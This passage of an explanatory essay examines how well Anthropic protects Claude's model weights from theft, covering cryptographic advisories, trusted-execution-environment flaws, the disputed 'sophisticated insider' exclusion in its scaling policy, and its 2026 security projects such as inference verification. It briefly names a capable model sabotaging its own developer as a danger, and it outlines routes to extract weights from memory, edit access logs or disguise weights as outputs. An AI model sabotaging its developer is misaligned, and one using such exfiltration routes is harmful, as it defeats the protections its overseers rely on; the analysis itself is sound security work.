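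This risk became more pressing in December 2026. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid. The centre's chief technology officer expected exploitation to remain "the domain of national security", which would make it a concern mainly at SL4 and SL5.

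Neither government has named the affected algorithms. The NSA told operators to look for several older or smaller ones, including DSA, EdDSA and most elliptic curves below a certain size. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, was more cautious, because the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, and the others may be secure.

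All the algorithms on that list are public-key algorithms, which use a pair of keys. AES, which would typically encrypt the weights, is a symmetric cipher that uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Its absence from the list proves little, since the NSA was asking only about key exchange, signatures and certificates. The recommended move to post-quantum standards is better evidence that AES is not the concern, because those standards replace public-key algorithms and would not fix a broken AES. The possible explanations that cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite gave in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* also concern public-key cryptography or quantum computing.

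If that reading is right, the discoveries would not help a thief who copied only the encrypted weights and a data key wrapped with AES. They could help a host that had also recorded the KMS sending the data key to the TEE, because public-key cryptography usually protects both the connection and the data key inside it. A host that could later break both layers would recover the data key and then the weights. If the KMS ran inside the TEE, the host would have no such exchange to record each time the model loads.

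Attestations also use public-key signatures, but a forged signature is useful only while the KMS still accepts the old algorithm. A developer that switches algorithms in time is therefore safe from forgery, though switching does not protect an exchange that someone has already recorded.

On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered long-term confidence in these lattices. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the NCSC judged the attack not to be a threat to post-quantum cryptography. Valsorda still recommends moving to the new standards as soon as possible.

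### What the remedies leave in place

For systemic risks, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend watching for newly disclosed flaws and installing patches promptly. This works only where a patch exists. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* reports that AMD patched one flaw that required physical access, although AMD considered the attack out of scope. But Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption on current processors through an update, so owners of those machines will have the weakness until they replace them.

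Software precautions have limits too. In *TDXRay*, a bulletin about side channels, AMD advises programmers to write code whose timing and memory use do not depend on secret data. Chuang and colleagues still extracted keys on an AMD machine from a program that followed this advice.

For SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts to search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights. The team might find a flaw before an attacker does, but the manufacturer would usually have to fix it. The team would also struggle to inspect closed hardware. MIRI's explainer calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with TEEs, and even a well-funded search could miss a backdoor planted in a chip.

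For introduced risks, the report recommends secure design, independent reviews, red-teaming (hiring experts to attack the system) and defence in depth (using several protections so that one failure is not enough to compromise the system). Reviews and red-teaming are good at finding a debug mode left on or a KMS rule that is too permissive. But they cover only the system as it was when tested, and an administrator can change a rule afterwards.

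Defence in depth can reduce the damage from TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from specific processors in locations known to be secure. The KMS would then reject a key stolen from a server elsewhere, but an insider at an approved data centre could still attack one of the approved processors.

The design keeps the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic themselves warn about harvesting, in which a thief copies encrypted data to decrypt later, which is a good reason not to store the most dangerous models there. Changing the keys does not protect a stolen copy, and the KMS logs will not show an attempt to decrypt it elsewhere.

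## How far does Anthropic protect its weights from its own hosting companies today?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude on their clouds, and all three also develop their own AI models. In May 2025, Anthropic widened an exclusion for "insiders" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Whether Anthropic promised to protect its weights from these companies depends largely on that exclusion.

### The insider exclusion of May 2025

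Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to be highly protected against a list of attackers that included "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees". It qualified the words "internal employees" in a footnote. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), that footnote sorts insiders by their access, whatever their skill:

- "Basic" insiders have no access, even temporary, to systems that process model weights. Anthropic promised robust controls against them.
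- "Sophisticated" insiders have lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic put them out of scope.

The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic changed it on 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, and called the change a minor revision.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each kind of danger the standard covered. It said a model that helps amateurs build weapons is dangerous mainly if many people get unguarded access to it, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft by one of a few employees. For a model that can do a junior researcher's job, the main danger it saw was that the model might sabotage its own developer, which could happen without theft.

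Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected the day after the activation. Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" meant, and he thought the phrase might cover a large share of its technical staff. He also doubted that a company could stop organised criminals without stopping its own employees, because criminals often break in through an employee's account. Criminals who did so formally remained in scope. But the same controls have to stop both groups, so a company that exempts itself from stopping employees has less reason to limit what their accounts can do. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by requiring a second person to approve access to the weights.

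Greenblatt also disputed the stated reasons. He argued that someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and that it could then spread to people who would misuse it. ASL-3 security also had to suffice until a model reached the ASL-4 threshold, and he estimated that AI might by then be making AI research about five times faster.

The timing made him suspect that Anthropic's security had fallen short of the old wording, though he thought most other companies' policies were worse. He acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. The dates alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

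### Could a hosting company take the weights?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, applied the policy to the hosting companies in November 2025. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued as follows:

1. Weights are at most as secure as the data centres that hold them, and Claude's weights are in ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres.
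2. Anthropic promised protection from corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at those three companies.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give such a team physical access to the servers, and a competent team could then extract the weights.
4. Anthropic is therefore probably not keeping its promise.

Habryka inferred the location of the weights from the many cloud regions where customers could use Claude. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers from its models, later gave this inference some support. It lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as available on all three companies' platforms and as needing ASL-3 protections, but does not give server locations. It lists AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds only for Claude Gov, a version for national security work, which fits Habryka's view that the commercial models run in ordinary facilities.

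Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every deployment environment and that "cloud environments are no different", but said he could not discuss particular partnerships. His reply addressed whether Anthropic protects its cloud copies as well as its others, but Habryka's complaint was that even the full set of protections would not stop the host. Habryka therefore asked him whether a host could extract the weights if its executives approved. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered privately that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

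Clinton and his colleague Holden Karnofsky relied on the insider exclusion, but Anthropic might have had a better argument in the policy's exclusion of around ten well-resourced non-state groups that can develop attacks using previously unknown flaws. Anthropic defined this exclusion by what a group is capable of, so it could cover a host even if, as Habryka argued, the host would not need such an attack to take Claude's weights. Google runs a well-known team, Project Zero, whose job is to find unknown flaws. The three largest cloud companies could plausibly be among the ten, although Habryka argued that if Amazon and Google qualified, far more than ten organisations would.

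The claim about physical access is the hardest to check from outside. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had camera feeds from its hosts' data centres or access logs that the hosts could not alter. A host's team could edit the logs, or redirect traffic so that a new copy of Claude started on a machine it had prepared, and then read the weights from memory. As evidence, he cited the 2025 report on confidential inference. He argued that most of its recommendations were not standard practice and that Anthropic would be unlikely to ask for measures its hosts already had. His inference is reasonable, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic did not report which measures any of Anthropic's hosts had in place.

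One commenter objected that AWS's Nitro system gives no AWS employee a way to log in to a customer's machine, and that NCC Group's review had found no gap in this. Habryka answered that blocking logins does not stop someone who can tamper with the hardware. Battering RAM and TEE.fail support his point for Intel and AMD processors, but neither demonstrated an attack on Nitro.

Karnofsky doubted that a host would try to steal the weights. He did not think these companies had teams for stealing from partners with executives' approval, or that executives were likely to approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. Habryka also thought an attempt unlikely, guessing that there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider it worth the risk within the next year. But he pointed out that Anthropic's promise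 to protect against certain kinds of attacker did not exclude those unlikely to attack.

Karnofsky's best argument was that theft by Amazon would add little to the danger ASL-3 was meant to address. At that level of capability he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups, and he thought it enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. The argument is persuasive for the models of 2025, because a cloud company that copied Claude would have good reason to keep it from terrorists. It becomes less persuasive as models get closer to automating AI research, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft would then have much more to gain from a competitor's weights. Karnofsky himself allowed that theft by a hosting company could matter at higher capabilities.

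### Who counts as an insider

Karnofsky took "insider" to include people with authorised access at partner companies, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He argued that such people are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work, and that Anthropic has its own commercial reasons to keep their number small. Habryka thought the word meant Anthropic's employees and at most its contractors. He objected that, under the broader reading, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executives of its competitors without breaching its policy.

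Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about how many people the exclusion would cover. Habryka guessed 2,000 to 3,000 under Karnofsky's definition, but said that he and the people he consulted had assumed 50 to 100 when they read the policy. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders, and that he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

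Habryka counted everyone who could reach the machines, because the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", while Karnofsky counted only people with permission to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky later acknowledged this and said he did not know why the footnote was worded as it was. He considered a host's employees in scope if they had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said he did not know all the details and that the judgement was not his to make.

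That answer narrowed the exclusion considerably. If a data-centre technician is in scope, Anthropic cannot excuse a theft by calling the technician an "insider". Whether Anthropic kept its promise then depends on whether physical access is enough to steal the weights. Its staff gave an assurance about this but no evidence.

The text of version 2.2 favours Habryka's definition. Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees", and in the changelog it justified the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft. The best textual evidence for Karnofsky is the phrase "malicious employees and other insiders" in a later version. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would decide what any unintentionally ambiguous wording meant, and the company would aim to clarify it in the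 next update.

### What became of the wording

Habryka suggested an explicit exception for major hosting companies, a different word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least a definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision. In the next update, the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped the disputed passage instead of clarifying it. Anthropic explains in Appendix B of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it found lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models and now uses ASLs only to describe the protections on existing ones. The changelog still contains the 2025 explanation about employees.

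The February 2026 Risk Report kept the earlier terms. Anthropic wrote that its security programme was meant to protect ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, including "corporate espionage actors", and that sophisticated insiders remained out of scope. It still defined those insiders by their access to systems that process weights, and did not say whether a hosting company's staff could be among them.

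Anthropic's reason for excluding sophisticated insiders from its protections has changed. In 2025 it argued that the danger did not warrant protection against them. In 2026 it wrote that defending against them would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic has therefore acknowledged that it cannot yet defend its weights against its hosts' staff, if they count as sophisticated insiders. Otherwise, it is claiming a protection that it has not publicly demonstrated.

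### The security projects of 2026

Anthropic describes its plans for stronger protection in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026 it listed candidates for "moonshot" security research and committed to starting one to three projects by 1 April. One candidate was a study of whether Anthropic could use confidential computing throughout the research and development of its models. Doing so would have gone well beyond the 2025 report's design for inference. Another was a trial in which everyone, including Anthropic's researchers, would use models through an interface and never handle the weights directly.

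By 2 April Anthropic had chosen two projects other than the confidential computing study. One was a mock secure research environment, a small-scale simulation of the company's main work under extreme security. It was to include isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security, so that Anthropic could estimate how much the security would reduce productivity. The other was provable inference, a way of showing which weights produced a given output.

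On 5 May Anthropic moved the mock environment's first deadline from 15 May to 30 September and shifted resources to a broader effort to harden its existing systems. After early discussions, the company was also "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the main parts of the project. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and begun putting some of the necessary controls into its real systems. It also planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". This plan is compatible with its doubts in May, because isolating inference is a narrower task than isolating all its research.

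An isolated network gives an outside hacker fewer ways to get in or send data out, but by itself it does not protect the weights from a host that controls the hardware. Physical security matters more against a host, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not focused on this part of the project.

Anthropic added goals for data-centre physical security and platform security in October. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more bare-metal servers, which run a company's software without a cloud provider's virtualisation layer underneath. Anthropic would not have to trust a host in its own data centre. If it rented a bare-metal server, it would avoid the host's virtualisation layer, but the host would still control the building.

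These goals are part of the broader hardening effort, in which Anthropic aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the planned improvements by July 2027. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems will automate AI research in early 2027. If they do, models that the most capable states would want to steal will exist before the work is finished.

### What inference verification checks

Provable inference, which Anthropic renamed "inference verification" in October, addresses tampering rather than theft. Anthropic worried that sophisticated attackers might alter a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own aims. If Anthropic could check that every output came from the approved weights, it would notice such a change.

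By October, Anthropic had a prototype running on production inference and had introduced cryptographic signing for the whole internal stream of tokens into and out of its models. The signing had caught one fault, which was harmless and extremely rare. Anthropic changed the name from "provable inference" because there are several ways to gain confidence in that stream, and the old name suggested a narrower method than it thought necessary.

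Verification protects the integrity of the weights but not their secrecy. If a host's engineer copies Claude's weights from a server's memory and leaves the original running, the original's answers still pass the check because they come from the right weights. The engineer can then run the copy on another machine, where nobody is checking. The TEE design that Irregular helped develop is meant to prevent this copying.

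Verification could make one kind of theft harder. Suppose an intruder can get data out only by disguising pieces of the weights as ordinary answers. The approved model would not have written those answers, so a strict enough check might catch them. A host with access to the hardware would not need to disguise the weights.

### Does Claude run inside TEEs?

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes ten notable controls on its weights. Besides familiar measures such as bandwidth caps, they include some that Anthropic had not described in May 2025. Privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour. Technical rules block anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks, even those with valid credentials.

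None of the ten measures is a trusted execution environment (TEE). Most of them restrict Anthropic's own accounts, devices and networks, and a host's technician could bypass those restrictions by accessing the server directly. The storage rules depend on the cloud company's own enforcement tools, so they offer little protection against that company.

Anthropic does not say in this list, version 3.4 of its policy or its roadmap updates that Claude runs inside TEEs. One participant in the online debate understood that it did, with keys released only when needed, but gave no source. Anthropic's purchase of the confidential computing company Opaque suggests interest in the technology but does not show that Anthropic uses it for Claude.

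The February list may also be out of date. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has its own section on weight security. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks was the main reason for changes throughout the report, including in its appendix on weight security.

The lack of a public statement is weak evidence, because Anthropic withholds some of what it does. It redacts its public roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, and shares the full version with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board. The candidate project of February 2026 is better evidence. It would study whether Anthropic could adopt confidential computing throughout its research and development, which suggests that Anthropic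 had not already done so, though it might still have been using TEEs for some inference.
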